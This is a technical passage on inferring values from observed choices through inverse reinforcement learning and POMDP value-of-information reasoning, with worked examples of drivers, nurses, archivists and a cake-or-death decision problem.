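With little data, maximum likelihood can give extreme answers here too. If we watch one driver take the detour three times out of three at 4 extra minutes, the best estimate of the value of avoidance is infinite. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, deals with this by giving every candidate reward function a probability:

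$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

$P(R)$ is the prior, $D$ is the record, and each factor in the product is the chance that someone with rewards $R$ would have taken the observed action. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman) describes this inference as running a model of decision-making in reverse.

Suppose each extra minute still lowers this driver's utility by 0.69, and avoidance is worth 2, 4 or 6 minutes, with equal prior probabilities for the three values. The driver would then take a 4-minute detour with probability 20%, 50% or 80%, respectively.

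| Value of avoidance | Before | After one detour | After three detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| 4 minutes | 33% | 33% | 19% |
| 6 minutes | 33% | 53% | 79% |

The average value is 4.8 minutes after one detour and 5.6 after three. If the program then chose for this driver and the detour took 5 extra minutes, it would take the school road after one observation and the detour after three. But no number of observations could raise the estimate above 6, because the prior gave higher values zero probability.

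### Choices as inequalities

Other researchers studied the same problem using influence diagrams. *Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2010) describes these as graphs with rectangles for decisions, ovals for chance events and diamonds for utilities. Arrows into a decision show what the person knows when making it. The methods for learning utilities from behaviour take the graph and its probabilities as known. They also assume that the person chose the action with the highest expected utility, so each observed choice gives an inequality that the utilities must satisfy.

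Suppose an archivist decides whether to release files. A release harms someone with probability $h$ and otherwise leads to a useful publication. Withholding a file changes nothing. Set the publication at 1 and the harm at 0, and let $v$ be the utility of changing nothing. The expected utility of a release is then $1 - h$. If the archivist releases a file with a 10% risk and withholds one with a 20% risk, we learn that

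$$0.9 > v \quad \text{and} \quad v > 0.8$$

Each choice works like a standard gamble that the archivist has answered by acting.

Any value between 0.8 and 0.9 explains both choices, so the method still has to pick one. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), a student project at Aalborg University, describes an algorithm called FLUF that picks the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the allowed region. With one unknown utility, this is the midpoint, 0.85. Values near the edges are less trustworthy because FLUF sometimes has to loosen its inequalities. When one decision follows another, the value of the first depends on what the person would do later, perhaps in situations that nobody has observed. FLUF allows for every possible later choice, which keeps the true utilities in the region but also lets in false ones. Hansen and colleagues instead fill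 in the unobserved decisions with guesses based on the observed ones. In their experiments, this was more accurate than FLUF and needed fewer observations.

FLUF builds on a 2001 method by Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, which starts with a prior probability distribution over utility functions, excludes the functions that break an inequality, and picks a likely one from the rest. The prior matters most when there are few observations. After the first release we know only that $v$ is below 0.9, and the midpoint of the allowed range is 0.45. If the prior is normal with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean after that release is 0.69. The prior can come from stated judgements. Bielza and colleagues describe earlier work in which Chajewska and Koller estimated such a distribution from interviews about how good or bad various outcomes would be. A designer could base the prior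 on what previous archivists said and then narrow it by observing the new archivist. Lei (2020) also combines a prior with constraints from past decisions.

Inequalities work badly when people contradict themselves. If the archivist later withholds a file with a 5% risk, $v$ has to be both above 0.95 and below 0.9. Even if we stop fixing the other two utilities at 1 and 0, the only utilities that fit make all three outcomes equally good, assuming publication is at least as good as harm. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, treat such choices as random deviations from a true utility function.

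In the simplest version, each choice has a fixed chance of being a deviation, say 10%. Suppose the archivist has released five files with a 10% risk and withheld one with a 5% risk. If $v$ is 0.85, only withholding the file was a deviation, and the probability of this record is $0.9^5 \times 0.1$, or about 6%. If $v$ is 0.97, all five releases were deviations, and the probability is about one in 100,000, so the method would keep the lower value. But if the withheld file was the most recent, the archivist may have become more cautious. Nielsen and Jensen have one algorithm that analyses all the choices together and another that adapts as choices arrive, which suits people whose preferences change. Both approached the true utilities after very few observations.

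### Demonstrators who fall short

Random deviations average out over many choices, but shortcomings that most people share don't. If most nurses skip a hygiene check when they are busy, a maximum-likelihood method will tend to learn that skipping it is good, because it gives higher rewards to whatever people do often. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, have a way to learn from several people none of whom behaves ideally. For each demonstrator $k$, the designer declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function $r$ that satisfies

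$$\max_{d}\, r \cdot d - r \cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

where $d_k$ records how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each state, with later actions discounted, and the maximum is over all possible behaviours.

Suppose one driver takes a detour of 5 extra minutes to avoid the school, and another drives past it to save 3 minutes. If both drivers chose perfectly and shared the same values, avoiding the school would have to be worth at least 5 minutes and at most 3, which is impossible. If the designer instead declares that the first driver's choice wasted at most 1 minute and the second's at most 2, avoiding the school is worth between 4 and 5 minutes.

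Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of rewards if the declared limits are correct, and that the method can recover good rewards without any near-optimal demonstrator if the demonstrators' different strengths cover enough of the task. They tested it on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. The error below is how far the truly best policy falls short under the learned reward, so zero is ideal.

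| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows a single, different shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows a single, different shortcut | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |

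In the last two rows, each demonstrator missed 19 of the 20 shortcuts. Maximum entropy learned the demonstrators' usual routes and hardly improved, while the new method combined what each demonstrator knew. In another test, a small language model learned to judge answers to arithmetic tasks from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. The model rated the perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 70% of the time on average when trained with the new method and 32% when trained with maximum entropy, which is worse than guessing.

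All these demonstrators were simulated, and each had a real strength to contribute. A greater difficulty for ethical programs is choosing the limits. A designer needs some idea of what good practice is before declaring that nurses fall at most 5% short of it. There may be no reward that fits limits that are too strict, while almost any reward fits limits that are too loose. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results on separate data, but this check also requires a standard of good performance.

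### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

The same formula can cover demonstrations and stated comparisons. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, build on a framework by Jeon and colleagues in which every piece of feedback is a choice $C$ from some set of options:

$$P(C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(C)}}{\sum_{C'} e^{\beta R(C')}}$$

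The number $\beta$ is higher for people who choose more consistently. In a comparison the person chooses between two options, but in a demonstration they choose one course of action from everything they could have done, which is usually too many options to sum over. Brown and colleagues' method, LEOPARD, replaces this set with behaviour that the program has tried. It ranks each good demonstration above all of the program's own attempts and each bad one below them. The program learns a reward from these rankings and the comparisons, practises with that reward, and repeats the process with its new attempts.

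Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with the usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, and with an earlier method that combines the two. LEOPARD scored highest on all four of their simulated control tasks. They also varied the mix of feedback:

| Task | Comparisons only | Good demonstrations only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 |
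| Walking near a cliff | −252 | 580 | 670 |
| Moon landing | −163 | −34 | −140 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 |

The mixture beat demonstrations alone on two tasks and lost on the other two, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This is good evidence for using LEOPARD when a designer already has both kinds of data, but weak evidence for collecting both. Adding examples of bad behaviour to the good demonstrations raised the score on the cliff task to 883 but lowered the scores on the other three, so records of misconduct might not always help an ethical program.

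A computer generated all the feedback from one true reward function, so the demonstrations and comparisons agreed about what was good. People's actions and opinions often conflict. Suppose that 80% of surveyed drivers on the school road say people should take the detour when it adds 6 minutes. If each extra minute still lowers the detour's value by 0.69, their answers imply that avoidance is worth 8 minutes, twice the value that their driving implies.

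Pooling the survey answers and driving choices would give a value that fits neither. With equal numbers of survey answers and driving choices at 4 extra minutes, the best fit is 6 minutes. The model then predicts that 80% of drivers take the 4-minute detour, although only 50% do. It also predicts that 50% of survey respondents recommend the 6-minute detour, although 80% do. A designer would do better to estimate the two values separately and then decide which one the program should follow.

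### What people do and what they say

Behaviour shows what people will give up when they bear the consequences themselves. Someone who recommends a 6-minute detour in a survey doesn't have to drive it every morning. This may be why people in the research that van Otterlo cites approved of self-sacrificing cars that they didn't want to buy. Behaviour can also reveal trade-offs that people couldn't put into words. Few drivers could tell an interviewer that avoiding a school is worth four minutes to them. Similarly, an archivist who has never thought about the utility of leaving things as they are still reveals a range for it by releasing some files and withholding others. Behaviour is also easier to record in large amounts than interview answers, as nobody could interview people about 110 million trips.

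Stated judgements can cover choices that nobody has faced, such as whether to use a road that hasn't been built. They can also include standards that people hold but don't live up to. A driver who speeds past a school every day may sincerely think it wrong, and a designer who wants a program to follow that standard has to ask the driver about it.

Asking also brings in people who make none of the recorded choices. The children and their parents bear most of the risk from traffic outside the school, but the record contains only the drivers' decisions. The four minutes measure how much time drivers will give up to avoid the school, so a designer who used them as the value of the children's safety would leave out the views of the children and their parents. Drivers might also be avoiding the school to stay out of traffic rather than out of concern for the children. Their routes alone can't show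 which, but an interviewer could ask.

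## What observed choices cannot determine

No record of the drivers' routes, however long, could show why they avoid the school. A parameter is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could determine its value. Many of the rewards behind people's behaviour are not identifiable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even knowing exactly how often a person takes each action in each state is not enough to determine the person's rewards.

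### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves a person's preferences in the same order, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic. But scale matters when a designer combines learned rewards with numbers from elsewhere. Doubling the learned rewards halves the relative weight of a hand-set penalty of 10 for a breach of privacy. A constant also matters when actions affect how long a task lasts. Adding 1 to the reward of every step would give a robot 2 extra points for taking five steps instead of three.

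Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, changes the rewards more thoroughly. Choose any number $h(s)$ for each state and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. The person receives a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving. After discounting, each payment cancels the bonus before it. The total for every course of action from the same starting state $s_0$ therefore changes by the same amount, $-h(s_0)$, and the best policy stays the same.

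Suppose a nurse in a corridor can turn left to the emergency bay, where treating a patient one step later is worth 2, or right to the office, where no action earns a reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, turning left is worth 1.8. If $h$ is 2 for the bay and 0 everywhere else, the new reward gives 1.8 for turning left and 2 − 2 = 0 for treating the patient. Both rewards predict the same behaviour in this building.

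In another hospital, the bay is on the right. A program with the original reward turns right. A program with the shaped reward may turn either way, depending on how it stores that reward. If it stores a bonus for entering the bay, the bonus moves with the bay and the program turns right too. But algorithms often learn a separate reward for each action in each state. The program would then have stored 1.8 points for turning left, and it would go to the office. Rawat and Rust make the same point about self-driving cars. If the algorithm fails to separate drivers' preferences from the way city traffic behaves, a car that drives well in the city may fail on rural roads.

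Cao and colleagues work out every reward that fits a given policy when people choose by the logit formula. Take any list of numbers $v(s)$, one for each state. Exactly one reward function produces the observed policy $\pi$ and makes $v(s)$ the total value of being in each state:

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, v(s')$$

The behaviour does not constrain $v$, so one number per state remains undetermined. The simulated firefighter in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' study had 1,200 states and seven actions, and therefore 8,400 rewards. The frequencies of the seven actions in each state add up to 1, so only six are independent. The behaviour therefore provides 7,200 independent facts, which leaves 1,200 numbers undetermined. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoided this problem by first learning the reward functions for the two values, so they had to infer only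 the weights from behaviour.

Setting every $v(s)$ to 0 gives $r = \ln \pi$, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. It fits any behaviour perfectly because it rewards actions according to how often people choose them. Suppose drivers split evenly over a detour that adds 5 minutes to the drive but passes a shop that saves them 1 minute later on. The trivial estimator gives both routes a reward of −0.69, and it still predicts an even split if the shop closes. But without the shop, the detour would be a minute worse than the school road, and at a loss of 0.69 in reward per minute, only 33% of drivers would take it. The error comes from treating people as if they never looked ahead, an assumption that Cao and colleagues find in many inverse reinforcement learning methods.

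### How likely an accident is and how bad it would be

The drivers' 2.77 for avoiding the school, equivalent to four minutes, is ambiguous in another way. If it comes entirely from the fear of hitting a child, it is the product of the risk drivers believe they run on each trip and the harm of an accident. A small risk of a vast harm gives the same product as a larger risk of a smaller harm.

Drivers would behave the same way in either case, but a machine with its own estimate of the risk would not. Suppose a self-driving car learns from accident records that the risk is 2 in a million per trip, and multiplies this by the estimate of harm it has learned from the drivers' choices.

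| Risk that drivers believe in | Harm that explains the four minutes | Longest detour worth taking for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4 million minutes | 8 minutes |
| 2 in a million | 2 million minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10 in a million | 400,000 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

The drivers' routes are consistent with every row. When the detour adds 3 minutes, most drivers take it, but a car built on the last row would drive past the school. Any ethical program that takes its probabilities from records and its utilities from behaviour can go wrong in this way, even if its probabilities are correct. The designer could instead give the car the four minutes as a single number, but the car would then repeat the drivers' choices, including any based on false beliefs, and it wouldn't adjust if a new crossing made the road safer.

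The same trade-off exists in any expected-utility model. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that a person assigns to state $s$, and $U(a,s)$ the utility of action $a$ in that state. Choose any positive number $c(s)$ for each state and define

$$P'(s) = \frac{c(s)P(s)}{Z}, \qquad U'(a,s) = \frac{U(a,s)}{c(s)}$$

where $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of every action is then its old value divided by $Z$, so the ranking of actions is unchanged.

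Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that if a person's preferences between uncertain prospects satisfy certain axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is equally good in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the probabilities depend on which outcomes we treat this way, using an example with two currencies. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first case and a dollar in the second. If a dollar is equally valuable to the trader in both cases, the trader considers them equally likely. If a yen is equally valuable in both, the trader is indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 in the second, and so must consider the first case twice as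 likely. The trader's bets can't show which assumption is right.

The ethical value of an outcome often depends on the state in this way. For example, many people think a patient's death is worse if the doctor could have foreseen it. A doctor who takes great care when a death is foreseeable may think that death is more likely in those cases, or that it is worse.

Economists usually resolve this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. For the drivers, this assumption selects the middle row of the table. If they really believe that the risk is 10 in a million, the learned harm is five times too large. Rawat and Rust note that methods which learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating any probabilities, still make this assumption implicitly. They also describe a case in which researchers could instead assume the rewards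 and infer the beliefs. Researchers can reasonably assign professional tennis players a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and then infer from their serves what they believe about their chances. The designer of an ethical program rarely has rewards that are so easy to agree on.

### Values and mistakes

So far, the people in these examples have chosen sensibly apart from random errors. Without that assumption, their behaviour reveals even less. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and so includes all the person's skills, biases and habits. The pair fits an observed policy $\pi$ if

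$$p(R) = \pi$$

They prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. This follows because one such planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

Consider a nurse who does a hygiene check on quiet shifts and skips it on busy ones. These four pairs all explain the record perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What a machine serving this reward would do |
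|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best option | The check is worth doing only on quiet shifts | Check on quiet shifts only |
| Chooses well but forgets under pressure | The check is always worth doing | Check on every shift |
| Follows a fixed habit | Nothing matters | Anything |
| Chooses the worst option | The first reward with its sign reversed | Check on busy shifts only |

Watching the nurse in more hospitals wouldn't rule any of them out, because a planner can specify behaviour for every hospital. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to the case where the machine's designer assumes nothing about the planner. The theorem implies that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the nurse's choices would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

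Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, as scientists normally do, doesn't rule out the last two rows. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The last row takes hardly more code than the first, since it only reverses two signs. The third row takes even less, because any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, and this one contains almost nothing else. The second row, which many people would find most plausible, needs extra code to specify how much pressure makes the nurse forget, and how often.

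One half of this argument is more secure than the other. In any ordinary programming language, reversing a sign or storing a habit takes little code, although Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the right answer has the shortest description. They only conjecture that realistic pairs are more complex, on the grounds that human biases involve a lot of numerical detail and that people disagree about what is rational.

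A machine that acts on the nurse's behalf needs to know which row is right, even though all the explanations predict the same behaviour, because the first two rows give it opposite instructions for a busy shift. In physics, the choice between such explanations might not matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, says that when two theories will always make the same predictions, we could use either.

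If the nurse is asked and says she regrets the checks she skipped, her answer seems to favour the second row. But her answer is only more behaviour, and it would also fit a planner that made her say the opposite of what she valued. A sensible designer would ignore such a planner, but the reason for ignoring it has to come from outside the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge each other's values and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, could determine the rest. But the agreement has limits. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values.

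Another reply is that apparent mistakes may be sensible uses of limited time and attention, or may have been sensible in the conditions in which humans evolved. This assumption would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think applying it would be extremely hard in practice, and object that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

### Biased and ignorant choosers

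Evans and colleagues supply some of the missing assumptions by specifying which mistakes people make. Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of an outcome $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose the hygiene check requires effort with a disutility of 2 for the nurse that day and protects a patient the next day, which she values at 3, and that $k = 1$ per day. On the day of the check, the protection counts for 3/2 = 1.5, so she skips it. A week ahead, the effort counts for 2/8 = 0.25 and the protection for 3/9 = 0.33, so she plans to do the check. An algorithm given only the skipped checks and assuming no discounting would infer that she values the patient's protection at less than 2.

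In Evans and colleagues' examples, people walk through a small town to find somewhere to eat. A "naive" walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A "sophisticated" walker foresees this and takes a longer route. The algorithm calculates how likely many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and random error would be to produce each walk. From the first walk, it infers that the walker is either very erratic or naive. A naive walker must value the café more than doughnuts, having set out for it, but not by enough to resist the shop. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the second walker may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

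In another example, someone goes out three times and ends up with doughnuts twice. The algorithm gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, whereas a version that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. But 59% is not much better than even odds, and it rises if the designer's prior treats very erratic choices as less likely.

Evans and colleagues also showed the two walks to 120 people, who had already seen the walker go straight to the café on earlier trips. Of the possible explanations, they rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding it highest for the second. The model therefore agrees with common sense about temptation, but this isn't independent evidence that common sense is right, because the model and the ratings both depend on the assumption that a person who gives in can still prefer the other option. This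 is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, though most people would accept it.

### Attitudes to risk

Caution can also look like a difference in values, because most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people maximise their expected total reward. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) gives a counterexample. Offered €50 for certain or an even chance of €200, a cautious person might take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far but gamble if they have already earned €100. If the state doesn't include past earnings, no reward for the available actions can explain why the person chooses differently.

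Lazzati and Metelli therefore add a function $U$ that describes the person's attitude to risk and applies to the total reward. The person chooses the policy that maximises

$$E\Big[U\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big)\Big]$$

The function $U(x) = \ln(1 + x)$, for example, fits the cautious person. If the person starts with nothing, the certain €50 scores 3.93 and the gamble 2.65. If they start with €100, the scores are 5.02 and 5.16, so the gamble now scores higher. The same reasoning could apply to harm. An archivist who stops taking risks with files after a release hurts someone may have had the same values throughout.

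To test the model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people what they would do at each point in a five-step problem about money. They measured how far each person's choices fell short of the best possible under several candidates for $U$. The average shortfall was 28% when $U$ was linear, as standard methods assume, and 13% when it was a square root, which represents caution. It was 45% when $U$ represented a liking for risk. Even with so few people and a single problem, the large gap between the first two figures suggests that a model fits people's choices much less well if it ignores caution.

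As a fourth candidate, Lazzati and Metelli fitted a separate $U$ to each person using standard gambles. The average shortfall was 22%, worse than when the same square root was used for everyone. They suggest that people couldn't consistently apply their attitude toward a single gamble over five steps, and that the square root may happen to suit this problem. Either way, utilities fitted to simple gambles may not carry over to sequences of decisions.

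Even when the rewards are known, choices observed in one environment don't determine $U$. Two of the 15 people made choices that fitted all four candidates almost equally well. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two functions can fit the same behaviour but lead to entirely different policies when the transition probabilities or rewards change. They also prove that the complete set of best policies for every possible environment would determine $U$ uniquely, but nobody could collect that much data. Learning the rewards and the attitude to risk together is even harder, and they leave it to future work.

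### When the model of the person is wrong

Designers have to choose a model of how people decide, and it will usually be wrong in places, a problem known as misspecification. Lazzati and Metelli, citing analyses by Skalse and Abate, warn that misspecification can spoil a learned reward whether the designer uses the reward to describe people, predict them or imitate them.

More data may not correct the error. If the nurse with hyperbolic discounting skips the check another thousand times, an algorithm that assumes no discounting will only infer more strongly that the check isn't worth doing. Kim and colleagues prove a related result about learning from several imperfect demonstrators. They construct data on which the error of standard maximum-entropy and ranking methods stays above a fixed size. Their own method, which uses declared limits on how far each demonstrator falls short, would recover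 suitable rewards from the same data to any desired precision.

An algorithm could also try to learn the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising. It starts with a planner that makes only random errors, then adjusts it to fit people who make systematic ones. This starting point is a normative assumption, since it rules out planners far from rational. Lazzati and Metelli object that the approach needs many demonstrations, possibly from several environments.

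### Narrowing the possibilities

Observing the nurse in a second environment would settle the case of the two hospitals. If she turns right when the emergency bay is on the right, she wasn't valuing left turns for their own sake. Cao and colleagues prove that the choices of two people with the same rewards but different discounts or transition probabilities reveal those rewards up to a constant, if their situations differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for this.

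Observing nurses with different discounts helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. If treating the patient is worth 2, a nurse with a discount of 0.9 turns left 86% of the time in the first hospital, and one with a discount of 0.5 does so 73% of the time. If turning left is itself worth 1.8, both do so 86% of the time. With about 80 observed choices from each nurse, the gap between 86% and 73% would be twice its standard error. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, the gap would shrink to a quarter of a percentage point, and the designer would need about 160,000 choices from each. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when two situations are too alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour become large errors in the rewards.

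The method also assumes that both people have the same rewards, which is doubtful for ethical values. Observing one person in several environments avoids this assumption. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the learner choose the environments. Designers of ethical programs have less freedom, because they may not make a road more dangerous to see how drivers respond. They mostly have to wait for changes such as a new speed bump or a ward that moves. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new situations don't need this evidence, because they are the same under every reward that fits the observed choices.

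To separate beliefs from harms, a designer has to know what people believed when they chose. Lazzati and Metelli told their participants all the probabilities. A designer could similarly show drivers the accident figures before recording their routes. If drivers accept that the risk is 2 in a million and still give up four minutes, the harm is 2 million minutes. The designer could instead ask drivers for their own estimates, but small probabilities are as much of a problem here as in standard gambles.

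Normalising assumptions fix some rewards in advance so that behaviour can determine the others. Researchers usually choose an "anchor" action whose reward they claim to know in every state, which supplies exactly the one number per state that behaviour cannot determine. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction in which researchers set the value of stopping to zero. That is plausible for readers, but the corresponding anchor for an archivist would be withholding a file, and the reward assumed for that could easily be wrong.

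Suppose the archivist releases a certain kind of file 73% of the time, so releasing it is worth 1 more than withholding it. If withholding is worth 0, releasing is worth 1. If withholding is instead worth −1, because somebody needed the file, releasing is worth 0. Both versions fit the record. Suppose the archive then allows the release of an edited copy, which a review board has scored at 0.5. The full release is still the best option in the first version, but the edited copy is best in the second.

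Another normalising assumption is that rewards depend only on states, not on actions. Rawat and Rust describe a method that uses it to learn the reward and the shaping term separately. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, the learned reward was good enough to teach the robot to crawl after two of its legs stopped working, while a method that didn't separate the two terms failed completely. The method is guaranteed to separate them only if each action has just one possible result in a given state. The assumption also excludes many ethical norms, because a reward that depends only on states can't penalise a lie if lying and telling the truth lead to the same state.

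None of these remedies separates values from mistakes, so the designer has to decide which departures count as errors. Evans and colleagues make that decision when they include impatience and false beliefs in their model, and the designers in Kim and colleagues' work make it when they declare how far each demonstrator falls short. In a hospital, the decision is partly a professional judgement. A nurse who skips checks on busy shifts may have forgotten them or may have rightly put urgent patients first. The answer depends on nursing standards, which are not in the shift records.

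## Learning what is valued while acting

A program can start work before its designer has settled its utilities. It can begin with several candidate utility functions and a probability for each, then revise the probabilities as it acts and asks people questions. It also has to decide when to ask, because questions take up people's time and some answers wouldn't change what it does.

### The right utilities as a hidden fact

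The standard model for acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Abel and colleagues define it by adding two components to the five of an ordinary Markov decision process. One is a set $\Omega$ of possible observations. The other is an observation function $O(\omega \mid s', a)$, the chance of observing $\omega$ when action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The program never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief $b$, which gives every state a probability, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

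$$b'(s') \propto O(\omega \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the program then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Abel and colleagues make the correct utility function part of the hidden state. A person's answer to a question about values is then an observation, like a reading from a sensor. A demonstration is also an observation if the program interprets it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

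Their simplest example comes from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) and is based on a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. A program assigns a 50% probability that baking people cakes is ethical and a 50% probability that killing them is. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion which is right. Baking is worth 1 if baking is right, killing is worth 3 if killing is right, and the wrong action is worth 0.

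| Policy | If cake is right | If death is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |

Asking is the best policy here, but the companion is always right and the question is free. Suppose instead that the answer is wrong with probability $e$. Asking and following the answer is then worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-e)\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-e)\times 3 = 2(1-e)$$

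which beats killing only if $e$ is below 0.25. At exactly 0.25, an answer of "cake" leaves a 25% chance that death is right, so baking and killing are both worth 0.75. With a less reliable companion, the program would kill whatever the answer was, so it would gain nothing by asking.

The program might still gain from asking twice. If $e$ is 0.3 and the errors are independent, it can bake only when both answers are "cake" and kill otherwise. This policy is worth 0.245 + 1.365 = 1.61, more than the 1.5 for killing without asking.

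Even with a perfect companion, the program kills three people if the answer is "death", and scores 3 for it. Asking can only settle which of the designer's candidates is right, and killing is one of them. If the program can't ask, it kills whenever the probability that killing is right exceeds 25%. The example has no penalty for killing people wrongly. A penalty of more than 2 would make baking the better choice for a program that couldn't ask.

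Van Otterlo wrote the example as an ethical program and raised the number of potential victims to seven, which makes killing worth 3.5 and asking worth 4. When van Otterlo gave asking a penalty of 20, the program killed without asking. Any penalty above 0.5 would have had the same result.

### What an answer is worth

The 0.5 is the value of information, which is how much the program expects an answer to improve its decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the standard calculation, which dates from the 1960s. Let $\theta$ stand for what the person might want. The value of acting now, with belief $b$, is that of the best available action:

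$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

A question $q$ might get any of several answers $y$, each leading to a new belief $b_y$. Its value is

$$VoI(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

and the program should ask only if this exceeds the cost of asking. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, an answer can't have a positive value if it changes neither the program's beliefs, nor its permissions, nor the values of its actions.

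Abel and colleagues' other example, the burning room, shows how sensitive this calculation can be. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route earns 10 points for saving the object, but in a fire it has a 70% chance of destroying the robot. The long route avoids the flames and earns 6, but in a fire there is a 5% chance that the object is ruined before the robot arrives. Losing the object subtracts 10 points. Losing the robot subtracts 20 if the person values it more than the object, and 5 otherwise. The robot can ask which the person values more, but asking subtracts 0.5.

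If the person is equally likely to value the robot or the object more, the robot should take the long route in a fire without asking, although Abel and colleagues conclude that it should ask. They give the long route a value of 5.7 in a fire. The short route is worth −11 if the person values the robot more and 6.5 if the person values the object more. A robot that knows the person's preference takes the better route each time and averages (5.7 + 6.5)/2 = 6.1. Without knowing it, the robot's best choice is the long route, at 5.7. Knowing the preference therefore adds 0.4, but asking lowers the value by more than that. Abel and colleagues missed this because they compared asking only with policies that take the same route whether or not there is a fire. In a footnote, they dismiss policies that react to the fire without asking as uninteresting.

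Their 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for a ruined object. Van Otterlo's version includes this loss, so the long route is worth 5.2 in a fire. Knowing the answer is then worth (5.2 + 6.5)/2 = 5.85, an improvement of 0.65, so asking is the better choice after all. With a 50% chance of fire, van Otterlo reports totals of 7.675 for asking in a fire, 5.625 for always taking the short route and 5.6 for always taking the long one. He doesn't list the closest alternative, a robot that never asks and takes the long route only in a fire, which scores 7.6.

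For the case where the fire destroys the robot, Abel and colleagues also assume that the object is lost when they calculate the −11 but saved when they calculate the 6.5. If it is lost in both calculations, the short route is worth at most 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, even to someone who values the object more. The long route is then best whatever the person says, so the answer has no value.

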